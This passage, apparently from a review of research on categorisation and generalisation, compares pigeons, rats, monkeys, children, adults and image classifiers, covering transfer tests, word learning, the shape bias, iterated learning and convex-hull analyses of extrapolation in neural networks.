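Qadri and colleagues then tested the birds on ten small clusters of discs scattered around the space. One rule-based bird got 86% right and did best far from the bound, as expected of a learner that extends a rule. The other two got 65% and 69% and seemed to do better close to the bound, so they may have relied more on the particular values seen in training. The information-integration birds got between 61% and 68% right. They could generalise to some new discs, mostly those close to the training region, but none of them extended the diagonal bound.

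Rats can generalise an information-integration structure better than people can. Thalmann and Schulz describe a 2014 experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues in which both species, after enough training, learned rule-based and information-integration structures equally well. The rats then classified new items about as accurately with either structure, but people's accuracy dropped substantially with the information-integration one.

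Vermaercke and colleagues concluded that the rats categorised items by their similarity to the training examples. People may have looked for a simple rule where none worked well. The rats' success is compatible with the pigeons' failure on items far from the training examples, because similarity is a better guide to items nearby.

### Does the transfer test need two systems to explain it?

The transfer test is less balanced than it looks. In the rule-based structure, the new discs differ from the old ones mainly on the dimension that is irrelevant to the category. If fineness determines the category, for example, the learner sees familiar degrees of fineness at unfamiliar tilts. In the information-integration structure, the new discs differ on both dimensions, and the category depends on both.

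A single system based on similarity can therefore produce the same results. In the pigeon experiment, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 100, the information-integration training categories averaged (21, 40) for A and (40, 21) for B. In the untrained region, A averaged (60, 79). The table gives two measures of the distance from this new A average to the average of each trained category. The first is the sum of the differences on the two dimensions, as in Nosofsky's formula with r equal to 1, and the second is the straight-line distance.

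| Structure and measure of distance | To trained A | To trained B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, differences added | 55 | 82 |
| Information-integration, differences added | 78 | 78 |
| Rule-based, straight line | 55 | 61 |
| Information-integration, straight line | 55 | 61 |

If a learner stores only averages and measures distance by adding the differences on each dimension, it will transfer the rule-based categories but have to guess with the others. COVIS explains this result with two systems. If the same learner uses straight-line distance, it should transfer both structures equally well. The pigeons didn't, which suggests that they treated tilt and fineness at least partly as separate dimensions. Qadri and colleagues fitted several models to the birds' choices and likewise concluded that pigeons use dimensions and associations together.

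A learner could also transfer poorly because it has found a rule that works only in the training region, so poor transfer doesn't show that it had no rule. With the pigeons' information-integration categories, a bird that called every disc with a tilt below about 31 an A and every other disc a B would get about 90% of the training discs right, well above the 80% needed to finish training. In the untrained region, it would call almost every disc a B and get half of them right.

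People often use such shortcuts. Donkin, Newell and colleagues, in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, taught 62 students four categories of lines that varied in length and angle and were separated by diagonal bounds. A student who linked each category to one extreme, such as very short or very steep lines, could do nearly as well as one who used the diagonal bounds. To detect these shortcuts, the researchers added 125 new lines in the corners and centre of the space, where a student using a shortcut would often choose a different category from one using the diagonal bounds.

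If the analysis had compared only the usual few models and left out the new lines, 89% of the students would have seemed to use an information-integration strategy. With 27 models and the new lines, only 48% clearly did. Donkin and colleagues warn that the usual method could also mislead researchers studying ageing and brain damage, who often interpret a change of strategy as damage to one of the two systems.

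Given these objections, the transfer results alone can't establish that people or animals have two systems. The objections don't disprove COVIS, which also rests on evidence from brain damage and from changes to feedback.

### Combinations of two features

Animals also differ from people on the six problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins devised. In Type II, the category depends on a combination of two features, and in Type IV it depends on the majority of three. People usually learn Type II faster, but Schlegelmilch and colleagues cite studies in which pigeons and monkeys learned Type IV faster. We would expect the animals' order from learners that go by overall similarity, which favours Type IV.

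Macaques readily focused on one dimension of the striped discs, so an inability to attend selectively probably doesn't explain the monkeys' trouble with Type II. In CAL, the model by Schlegelmilch and colleagues, people solve Type II by learning when to reverse a simple rule, so monkeys may lack a quick way to do this.

However, the difference between species may be one of degree. Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011) found in *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans* that both species had substantial difficulty with exclusive-or categories. The macaques were still only about 75% correct after thousands of trials. And people lose their usual advantage on Type II when nobody tells them to look for rules.

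### Same and different

A rule about sameness can apply to items that share no features with the training examples. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed honeybees a colour at the entrance to a maze, then let them choose between two arms. The arm with the same colour led to sugar water. After this training, the bees also matched striped patterns, which they had not seen before. Other bees, trained to match smells, also matched colours, and some learned to choose the item that did not match.

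The bees may have relied on familiarity instead of comparing the two items. A bee's brain may respond more weakly to an item it has just seen, and the bee could learn to approach whatever produces the weaker response. In 2018, Alex Cope and colleagues built a simple network modelled on the insect brain that solves the task this way. A bee using this method can transfer what it learned to any colour or pattern, but only because all repeated items share the property of being familiar.

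Pigeons can use a different shortcut. Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and colleagues taught them to report whether 16 small pictures were all the same or all different, and the birds transferred this to new pictures. They could have done so by judging how varied the display was. Entropy, one measure of variety, is 0 bits for identical pictures and log₂ n bits for n different ones. A display of 16 different pictures therefore has an entropy of 4 bits, but a display of two has only 1 bit. If birds go by entropy, they should often call two different pictures "same", because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4. Pigeons made this mistake when the displays contained few pictures.

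Anthony Wright and Jeffrey Katz avoided this problem by using two pictures at a time. Monkeys and pigeons transferred poorly after training with eight pictures, but improved as the training set grew. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones after training with 128 pictures, and pigeons did after 256. More examples may have helped them find the relation between the two pictures. A larger set also makes a new picture more likely to resemble a familiar one, but resemblance to single pictures wouldn't help unless the animals had also learned something about the pairs.

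Transfer between different kinds of items is less consistent. Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, trained two macaques to choose a different object from the one they had chosen last. Both then applied the rule to locations within the first session. But Joël Fagot and colleagues found that baboons that had learned to match relations between colours failed to do so with shapes. The chimpanzee Sarah reportedly completed analogies, and the parrot Alex reportedly named the property that two objects shared, but *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (2015) calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions from these striking reports about individual animals.

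That study compared the three species on a task where similarity and a rule lead to opposite predictions. Suppose A and B each lead to food alone, but not together. C and D also each lead to food alone, and the learner has never seen them together. If it goes by similarity, it should expect food from the pair, because both parts predict food. If it has learned the rule that a pair has the opposite outcome to its parts, it should expect none. The rats and pigeons went by similarity, while the people followed the rule.

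In David Shanks and Richard Darby's original 1998 version of this task, only people who had learned the training items well followed the rule. Those who had learned them less well responded by similarity, as the rats and pigeons later did.

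## How do people generalise from only a few examples?

Macaques needed thousands of trials to learn categories of striped discs, but a child can often work out what a new word means after hearing it used a few times. If someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog", "animal" or "spotted thing", so the learner needs an inductive bias to choose between them. Researchers have measured such biases and asked whether people could have learned them from earlier experience.

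### New words for familiar things

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed 22 adults photographs of one or three "feps" and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. If the fep was a Dalmatian, the pictures included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used vegetables or vehicles as the examples. They also tested 3- and 4-year-olds with toys. The children chose freely from all 24 toys in one experiment and answered yes or no about ten of them in another.

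The table shows how often people extended the word to other varieties of the same everyday kind, such as dogs of other breeds.

| Examples of the word | Adults | Children choosing freely | Children answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, such as a Dalmatian | 76% | 31% | 40% |
| Three of the same variety, such as three Dalmatians | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| Three different varieties, such as three breeds of dog | 91% | 47% | 75% |

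The second and third Dalmatians don't rule out "dog", so a learner who only eliminates meanings would have no reason to change their mind. A learner who counts how often features occur with the word would have no reason to either, because the features of dogs and those of Dalmatians were present every time. In the yes-or-no experiment, the experimenter named a single example three times, so the children weren't just responding to how often they heard the word.

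Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing with the size principle, which favours small categories more strongly as the number of examples grows. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. But a learner who used this principle and thought every possible set of objects equally plausible would conclude that the word applied only to the examples, because they are the smallest set that fits. To avoid this, Xu and Tenenbaum's model considers only groups that adults' similarity ratings place together, and gives a higher prior probability to groups that are more distinct from other objects.

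Suppose a learner considers only two meanings for a word, "Dalmatian" and "dog", treats dogs as a category four times as large, and initially favours "dog" by 12 to 1. Each Dalmatian example divides those odds by four. After one example they are 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the word covers other dogs, and after three they are 12 to 64, a 16% chance. These figures match the adults' results almost exactly, but a model with two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results.

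The children's results provide a better test. If the same factor of four applies, and a weaker initial preference gives a 40% chance after one example, the chance after three should be 4%. For the children who answered yes or no, it was close, at 6%. For those who chose freely, it should have fallen from 31% to 3%, but it only fell to 13%.

When a word was used for one Dalmatian, adults were much more willing than children to extend it to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that speakers usually name things at the level of "dog". If so, part of adults' initial preference for this level comes from words they learned earlier.

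### Does it matter how people see the examples?

The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study saw all three examples side by side. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that this made people compare the examples and notice what they shared. When their participants saw the examples side by side, they extended the word to 48% of the other varieties after one example and 11% after three. When the examples appeared one at a time for a second each, the pattern reversed, with 31% after one example and 53% after three. People were no more cautious after six examples shown one after another in the same place than after one, though the size principle predicts that they should be.

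But Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. In the experiments with examples in sequence, everyone saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated order from timing in 12 experiments with 50 people each. When the single examples came first, people generalised much more cautiously from three examples than from one, by more than a standard deviation, whether the three appeared together or in sequence. When the sets of three came first, the difference disappeared or slightly reversed.

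Spencer and colleagues checked the effect of order in two supplementary experiments and concluded that it did not matter. However, the figure was 25% after one example and 17% after three in the first experiment, and 16% and 11% in the second. These differences are much smaller than in their main experiment, which showed the examples side by side.

Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example. That would explain the caution after a single example, but it is harder to see why the same thing happened when the later Dalmatian had a different name. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided the problem of order by comparing different people. With 511 participants, they found the narrowing both when examples appeared together and when they appeared in sequence.

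The timing of examples still has some influence on how broadly people generalise. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials that each person saw first. People generalised more broadly when examples appeared one after another than when they appeared together, and more narrowly after three examples than after one. The number of examples had the larger effect, with a coefficient of 4.95 compared with 1.09 for timing.

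Caplan explains both effects with a model in which the learner builds a single meaning from the features they notice, rather than comparing the probabilities of many meanings. Seeing three Dalmatians at once gives the learner three chances to notice the spots, so "spotted" is more likely to become part of the meaning. If the dogs appear one at a time, the learner forms a meaning from the first one and changes it only when necessary.

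Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues propose another alternative in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, a model of interacting groups of neurons. It fitted Spencer and colleagues' results better than a version of Xu and Tenenbaum's model that could switch the size principle's repeated penalty on or off. But those results include the reversal that probably depends on trial order, so the better fit is weak evidence against Bayesian models in general.

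Outside the laboratory, children may need other clues to learn narrow meanings. *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* reports that children who met a word on separate occasions usually took it to mean "dog", even when it had always referred to Dalmatians. They learned the narrower meaning when they were also learning equally specific words that contrasted with it. Some also learned it when they heard "It's a kind of dog." In *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, Choe and Papafragou (2023) also emphasise contrast between words, as well as what a speaker is trying to convey.

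### Learning that shape matters

Children learning their first words don't have an adult's knowledge of categories, so they need another way to decide which features matter. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave an unfamiliar object a made-up name and asked young children which other objects had the same name. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material was different. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Many image classifiers, by contrast, rely more on texture.

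Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, describe evidence from Landau's group that by the age of three, children extend a new noun for an object by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. The grammar of the sentence therefore affects which feature they use, so children don't simply find shape more noticeable in every situation.

Yee, Smith and Jones note that attention to shape predicts how fast children's noun vocabulary grows. This could mean that attention to shape helps children learn nouns, that learning nouns teaches them to attend to shape, or both. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether each helps the other. Once a week for seven weeks, eight 17-month-olds played with objects with names such as "zup" and "dax". Each of the four names applied to two objects of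 the same shape but different size, colour and material. Another eight children had no training.

Afterwards, the trained children extended the names they had learned to new objects of the same shape 88% of the time. They also chose by shape 70% of the time when both the objects and the names were new, while the untrained children did so 34% of the time, about the same as guessing. According to their parents, the trained children learned 41 object names outside the laboratory over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups learned other kinds of words at about the same rate.

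Because the parents of the trained children might have started naming more things at home, Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment, giving three groups of eight children similar weekly sessions. One group repeated the original training, another played with the same objects without hearing names, and the third learned names for categories based on colour or texture. The first group extended new names by shape 65% of the time, compared with 32% and 34% in the other two. The faster growth in vocabulary also depended on learning both the names and the shape-based categories.

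The children who had played without names used shape for the objects they already knew, but not for new ones. So children can learn what four categories have in common without learning what to expect of the next category. Once a child has learned that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, one example is enough to extend a new name to objects of many sizes and colours. The groups were small, but the experiments show that eight objects and their names can be enough to create a preference for shape in a toddler.

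### Many views of the same few objects

Infants start to generalise names even earlier, although they may have seen few members of a category. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis recorded one child whose experience of ducks consisted mostly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is typical, using head cameras worn by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They looked for eight kinds of object, including cups, spoons and chairs, in images from 87 mealtimes.

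On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of a category, and the three most common objects accounted for 78%. But an infant sees the same cup upright, upside down, on the floor and half hidden by a hand. Many of these views look alike, but others differ greatly. Ramirez and colleagues call this mixture "lumpy", with clusters of similar images linked to one another.

They then tested whether a lumpy training set helps image classifiers. In one test, networks learned six categories, such as cars and chairs, each from about 600 computer-generated views of six objects. In the lumpy set, one object supplied 35% of the views, and in the uniform set, each supplied about 17%. The networks then classified objects they had not seen. A second test used photographs of animals' faces. In both tests, three kinds of network all did slightly better after lumpy training.

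The result is surprising because more varied examples usually help learners generalise. A possible explanation is that seeing one cup from many angles teaches a learner which changes in an image don't matter, and this knowledge also applies to other cups. The evidence from the animal faces is harder to interpret because the researchers added mirror images to the lumpy set to get enough pictures of the same animal. Adding mirror images is a common way to improve image classifiers, so it may explain some of the benefit there, though it can't explain the result with the computer-generated objects.

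The networks also received a correct label for every training image, while infants hear names for only some of what they see. Ramirez and colleagues have not yet tested whether infants learn better from lumpy experience. Testing this would require changing which objects or views different infants see.

### A handwritten character from one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a model that could learn a handwritten character from one example. It represented a character as a small program for drawing a sequence of pen strokes, each made from simpler movements, with rules for how the strokes join. Given a new character, the model searched for programs likely to have produced it. It could then classify another image as the same character or a different one, or draw a new version.

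In the main test, people and models were given one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to match a new drawing to one of them. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model and 13.5% for a standard image network. Judges also had trouble telling the model's drawings from people's.

The model had one example of each new character, but it had already learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to form and combine strokes. Removing either this knowledge or the model's ability to build characters from parts made it perform worse. Like the toddlers who had learned to expect objects with the same name to have similar shapes, the model needed little new information because it could use what it had learned from earlier categories.

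Neural networks later became much better at matching characters, mainly through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. In a 2019 review, Lake and colleagues found less progress on drawing new examples and working out a character's parts. By 2023, according to Victor Boutin and colleagues, image generators had begun to catch up with people at drawing, though people's drawings were still more original and easier to recognise.

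Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. As with the model for characters, this ability depends on extensive earlier training.

### Passing answers from person to person

Psychologists can also reveal people's expectations through iterated learning, in which one person learns from some examples and their answers become the examples for the next person. Each person's expectations slightly change the answers they pass on, so after enough people, the answers depend mostly on those expectations.

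Suppose each learner in a chain starts out giving a rising line a probability of 80% and a falling line 20%. Each learner receives a single clue, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and adopts one of the lines at random in proportion to the updated probabilities. They then pass on a clue that has a 75% chance of pointing to the line they adopted. If the first clue comes from a falling line, the first learner has a 66% chance of adopting a rising line. The chance is 78% for the second learner and 80% for the third and all later learners.

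Such chains settle at the prior because, if hypotheses occur as often as learners expect, so will the clues, and updating on those clues leaves the overall proportions unchanged. But this assumes that people choose hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. If each person in the example always chose the more probable hypothesis, everyone would adopt the rising line, because it still has a 57% chance after a clue for a falling line. Iterated learning can therefore show which hypothesis people prefer while exaggerating how strongly.

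A 2007 study by Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky found the drift towards rising lines in function learning. Most of their chains of nine people ended with a rising line, whether the first person had seen a rising line, a falling line, a curve or random pairs of numbers.

In 2014, Kevin Canini and colleagues applied the method to categories, using four sets of stimuli that differed in how easily people could identify their dimensions. When people could identify a dimension, the chains often ended with categories separated by a boundary on that dimension alone. Other stimuli led to different structures. These results fit the evidence that people find categories easier to learn when one separable dimension determines membership. With this method, the researchers did not have to decide in advance which structures to compare.

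### Deriving the preferences from realistic problems

Iterated learning shows what people prefer but not why. One possible reason is that these preferences suit the problems people usually meet. Testing this requires a large collection of realistic problems. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Claude 2, to generate about 10,000 category problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. The model also generated example values with the correct answers.

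The researchers then trained a neural network on these problems. For each problem, the network received items one at a time and predicted each label from the items and labels before it. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it had to learn any new category from the examples in its input. The researchers call the trained network ERMI, for "Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference". They did not train it on people's answers, but they did adjust the randomness of its choices to match people.

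The six problem types devised by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins were difficult for ERMI in the same order as for people. The mean squared difference between its learning curves and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a similar network trained on artificial problems. This comparison may overstate ERMI's advantage, because the artificial problems all had linear boundaries and so gave the other network little preparation for types such as II and VI, which no linear boundary can solve.

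Models that psychologists designed by hand came closer to ERMI's performance. Jagadish and colleagues estimated that ERMI best explained the choices of 43% of people on the six types, while an older Bayesian model that groups items into clusters best explained those of 41%. For the nonsense words used by Devraj and colleagues, the estimates were 32% for ERMI and 24% for the exemplar model. ERMI also relied more on examples with practice, as people do. On six of the seven untrained items in the 5-4 categories, it favoured the same category as people did, and on the other it favoured neither.

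The researchers used the same method for functions. About 75% of the relationships that Claude 2 generated were linear, and most of these lines rose. When extrapolating from scatter plots, ERMI was closer to people's drawings (mean squared difference 0.022) than a network trained on the mixture of functions that Lucas and colleagues had chosen by hand (0.042). These results suggest where a preference for rising lines, which Lucas and colleagues had to assume, could come from.

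However, a language model learns from what people write. If people expect simple relationships, they may describe the world as simpler than it is, and the problems the model generates would already contain the preferences that ERMI is supposed to explain. Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated problems with 28 real datasets and found that both had mostly linear boundaries and only a few important features. But they had reduced each real dataset to the four features that were most informative on their own, which tends to remove features that matter only in combination, as in Type II. The comparison therefore can't show that such combinations are rare in the world.

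Jagadish and colleagues propose changing the statistics of the generated problems to see which changes make the network more or less like people. Smith and colleagues had already done something similar with toddlers by teaching some of them names for colour and texture categories instead of shape categories.

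## Does an image classifier interpolate or extrapolate?

Psychologists who study extrapolation choose test items that lie away from the trained ones. People who build image classifiers usually train on part of a collection of pictures and test on the rest, so the test and training pictures are of the same kind. Many theories of why classifiers work therefore treat their task as interpolation. Yousefzadeh and Mollick argue that it is extrapolation, because the test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training set.

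Yousefzadeh and Mollick borrow from psychology the idea that extrapolation happens within the scope of a task. The students who learned how a substance affects arousal had to extrapolate to larger and smaller amounts of it, but nobody asked them about a different substance. Likewise, a classifier trained on vehicles and animals should recognise an unfamiliar truck, but nobody expects it to diagnose disease from a liver scan. They count only recognising the truck as extrapolation and call the scan out-of-distribution. They admit that the exact scope of a set of pictures is hard to define.

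### Distance to the hull

To find how far a new picture is from the hull, a program looks for the blend of training pictures that comes closest to it. If the training pictures are x₁ to xₙ and the new picture is x, the program chooses weights α₁ to αₙ that minimise

‖x − (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ)‖², where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. If the smallest distance is zero, the picture is inside the hull or on its edge. For the small light square at (2, 6), the closest blend is half of the Alpha at (1, 1) and half of the Alpha at (7, 7), which gives (4, 4). That point is 2.8 units away, a third of the hull's diameter (the largest distance between any two of its points).

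Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, made this calculation for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. It has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. Every test photograph was outside the hull, and the distances to the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaged 10%.

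These percentages look small partly because the diameter is so large, at 13,621 units, which is close to the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. The average distance between two training photographs is only 4,838 units, and the average distance from a test photograph to the hull is about 28% of that.

Yousefzadeh also reports that random pictures would be orders of magnitude further from their hull than real photographs are from theirs, but they can be at most about three times as far. A picture with random pixel values is about 4,080 units from uniform grey, and the hull of many such pictures contains their average, which is nearly uniform grey.

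*First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021) confirmed part of this work with handwritten digits, reporting that all 10,000 test digits in the MNIST collection lie outside the convex hull of the 60,000 training digits. It also describes a simple classifier that computes a separate hull for each category and assigns a new digit to the nearest hull. This classifier gets 98.5% of the test digits right without a neural network, so items outside the hull of the training data aren't necessarily hard to classify.

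### Moving pictures onto the hull

Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test photograph with the closest point on the hull. A trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, where guessing would give 10%. The replacements differed visibly from the originals, often in the parts that showed the object, and many were too vague for a person to recognise easily.

This shows that the distance to the hull is large enough to matter, but also that the hull is a poor guide to difficulty. The network did much better at extrapolating than at interpolating, since a point on the edge of the hull counts as interpolation. A plausible reason is that only 27% of the training pictures in the blends came from the same category as the test picture (Yousefzadeh, 2022, *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*). For one photograph of a cat, the four pictures with the largest weights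 included a car, a deer and a dog.

The result is different inside the network. Its last hidden layer turns each photograph into 64 numbers, which the final step uses to choose a category. The test photographs are still all outside the hull in this 64-dimensional space, so classifying them is extrapolation by definition, but moving them onto the hull doesn't change the network's accuracy. In this space, 78% of the pictures in the blends come from the right category. The hull is also closer than the nearest decision bound for 78.3% of test photographs. For the cat, the hull is 0.51 units away and the nearest bound is 2.55.

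### Why nearly everything is outside

Nearly all new items can fall outside the hull, even when they come from the same source as the training items and the training items far outnumber the dimensions. Suppose each item has 64 features that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A typical new item is about 8 units from the centre, because √64 is 8. The hull can contain it only if at least one training item reaches that far in the same direction. But along any one direction, the items follow a bell curve, and the furthest of 50,000 will usually reach only a little over 4 units. We would need more than a thousand trillion training items to expect even one to reach 8.

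Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. They conclude that, in high dimensions, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, where d is the number of dimensions. For 64 dimensions, this is about 67 million. The bell-shaped cloud requires far more points, and 50,000 photographs are too few in either case.

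They found the same pattern with real pictures. They used a trained network to describe each picture with 512 numbers, then kept only 10, 20 or 30 of these, chosen at random. The table shows how many test pictures were inside the hull.

| Collection | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
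| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Each column uses the same pictures, so whether they count as interpolation depends heavily on how many numbers the researcher keeps for each picture. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is not a useful indicator of how well a model generalises, and call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick reply that the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the distances to the hull are considerable even with 64 dimensions. But they are also considerable in the bell-shaped cloud, where a typical new item is nearly 4 units from the hull. That is about a third of the average distance between two items, a similar fraction to that for CIFAR-10 photographs in pixels.

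Such distances don't make a task hard either. Suppose the cloud consists of two categories whose centres are 6 units apart on one of the 64 dimensions. Almost every new item is outside the hull, but a prototype model would classify 99.9% of them correctly, because the other 63 dimensions are unrelated to the category.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick also compare CIFAR-10 with a set of credit-risk records, for which simple models do as well as deep networks. Only 54% of the test records were outside the hull, and their average distance from it was 1.5% of its diameter. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks have an advantage when a task requires more extrapolation. However, two datasets can't establish this, especially when they differ as much as photographs and financial records.

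### Photographs on a curved surface

Another reply is that natural pictures occupy only a small part of pixel space, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. If a few things, such as a car's angle and the lighting, account for most of the differences between pictures, the pictures lie near a curved surface with only a few dimensions, called a manifold. Researchers who give this reply argue that interpolation should be measured along the manifold.

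Suppose the training items are points on a circle, one every 10 degrees. A new point on the circle at 5 degrees is outside their convex hull, because the hull's edge runs straight from the point at 0 degrees to the one at 10. But measured along the circle, the new point is halfway between those two training points.

Balestriero and colleagues tested a line that bends through several dimensions. One number is enough to specify a position on the line, but the training set still had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the line passed through. This is a good argument against expecting test items to fall inside the ordinary hull just because the data lie on a manifold. It doesn't affect the proposal to measure along the line instead of using the hull.

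Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 units. A second network compressed their activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed it. With eight numbers, and sometimes with four, the original network classified pictures as well from the reconstruction as from the real activity, so the compressed version had kept the information needed for classification. Almost all the test pictures were inside the hull when the activity was compressed to eight numbers or fewer, and about half were with 16.

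These results counter Yousefzadeh and Mollick's claim that there was no evidence for a space in which the test pictures lie inside the hull. However, reducing the number of dimensions makes any new item more likely to fall inside the hull. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation when judged by the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold. Freeborn also thinks networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold.

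### Distance as a predictor of errors

About half the test pictures were inside the hull in the 16-dimensional maps, so Bonnasse-Gahot used those maps to compare how well the hull and the distance to the nearest training picture predicted errors. Distance was the better predictor. Pictures close to a training picture were usually classified correctly even outside the hull, and errors became more common with distance even inside it. Some measures of distance gave exceptions when simpler networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs, which those networks did poorly.

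This resembles a generalisation gradient, but the distances come from a space that the network built to separate the categories. A picture that is hard for the network to classify may end up between the categories, far from most training pictures, so its distance may partly reflect that difficulty rather than explain it.

The hull can still help to identify unusual pictures. Yousefzadeh looked for photographs far from the hull in the 64-dimensional space but close to a decision bound. One photograph, of a bird with parallel wires above and below it, was 2.14 units from the hull and 0.37 from the nearest bound. After Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, it was 0.61 units from the hull and 1.23 from the bound. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) develops this approach by measuring the distance to each category's hull separately.

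### Beyond the trained range

*Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test closer to psychologists' experiments. It uses pictures of a green square that varies in size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position, with 42 levels of each. The network has to complete analogies. For example, if square B is two levels larger than square A, it must choose a square that is two levels larger than square C. There are seven options, so guessing would be correct about 14% of the time.

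Webb and colleagues trained the networks only on levels 1 to 7 of every dimension. They then tested them on higher levels, so every test square was outside the trained range on all four dimensions. The table shows the average accuracy of eight networks of each kind.

| Levels in the test | Standard network | Network with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (trained) | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| 8–14 | 23.9% | 77.0% |
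| 15–21 | 23.4% | 73.2% |
| 22–28 | 19.1% | 72.5% |
| 29–35 | 17.8% | 71.7% |
| 36–42 | 16.7% | 61.6% |

Accuracy fell with distance from the trained range, but most of the drop occurred just outside it. The standard network had learned little about the relation between squares that it could apply to larger squares.

Normalisation helped by removing absolute values. For each feature the network had extracted, normalisation subtracted the average over the four squares in an analogy and divided by their standard deviation. If a feature matches size exactly, squares at levels 1, 3, 4 and 6 produce the same numbers as squares at levels 36, 38, 39 and 41. The part of the network that compares the large squares then receives values within its trained range. The part that extracts the features still has to process squares of unfamiliar sizes, which may be why accuracy was not perfect.

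The designers supplied part of the solution by telling the network which four squares belonged together. When the normalisation mixed squares from different analogies, accuracy at levels 8 to 14 was only about 42%.

Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs requires a different kind of extrapolation from this test, so Yousefzadeh and Mollick's argument that the two are similar is misleading. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so nearly every pixel has probably been almost black in some and almost white in others. A new photograph is therefore usually within the trained range on each pixel, and only its combination of values is outside what the network was trained on. Webb and colleagues' squares are beyond the trained range on every dimension that matters. A standard network can be over 90% accurate on the photographs and close to chance on the squares.

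### Comparing classifiers with people

In experiments with two or three dimensions, the hull is much more informative. A few training items can enclose a large part of the space, and experimenters can leave a region empty where theories make different predictions. That nearly a third of people called small light squares Beta is evidence about how they had learned the categories. High accuracy on ordinary test photographs doesn't distinguish between theories in this way, even though those photographs are also outside the hull.

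Like the people who learned the squares, networks that have learned the same training items can disagree outside the trained region. Yousefzadeh trained small networks on two categories of points in two dimensions, using three training procedures. All the networks separated the training points perfectly, but their decision bounds could take different shapes outside the hull.

Classifiers and psychological models can also be compared by what they do very far from the training items. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that networks' predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. If the categories are equally common, that answer gives each the same probability, much as ALCOVE's choice rule leads to a guess far from its stored examples.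 But Yousefzadeh and Mollick note that a classifier may label a liver scan a truck with 100% confidence. People who follow a rule, by contrast, judge a very blue circle or a very large square confidently and for a reason that still applies to such extreme items.

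## Do image classifiers and people make the same errors when images are altered?

The best image classifiers now get about as many altered pictures right as people do, but they still tend to fail on different ones. Researchers can compare how many pictures people and classifiers get wrong, and which ones, because altered pictures have right answers, unlike the untrained squares in most category experiments. A photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog after someone blurs it or adds noise.

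### The same pictures for people and networks

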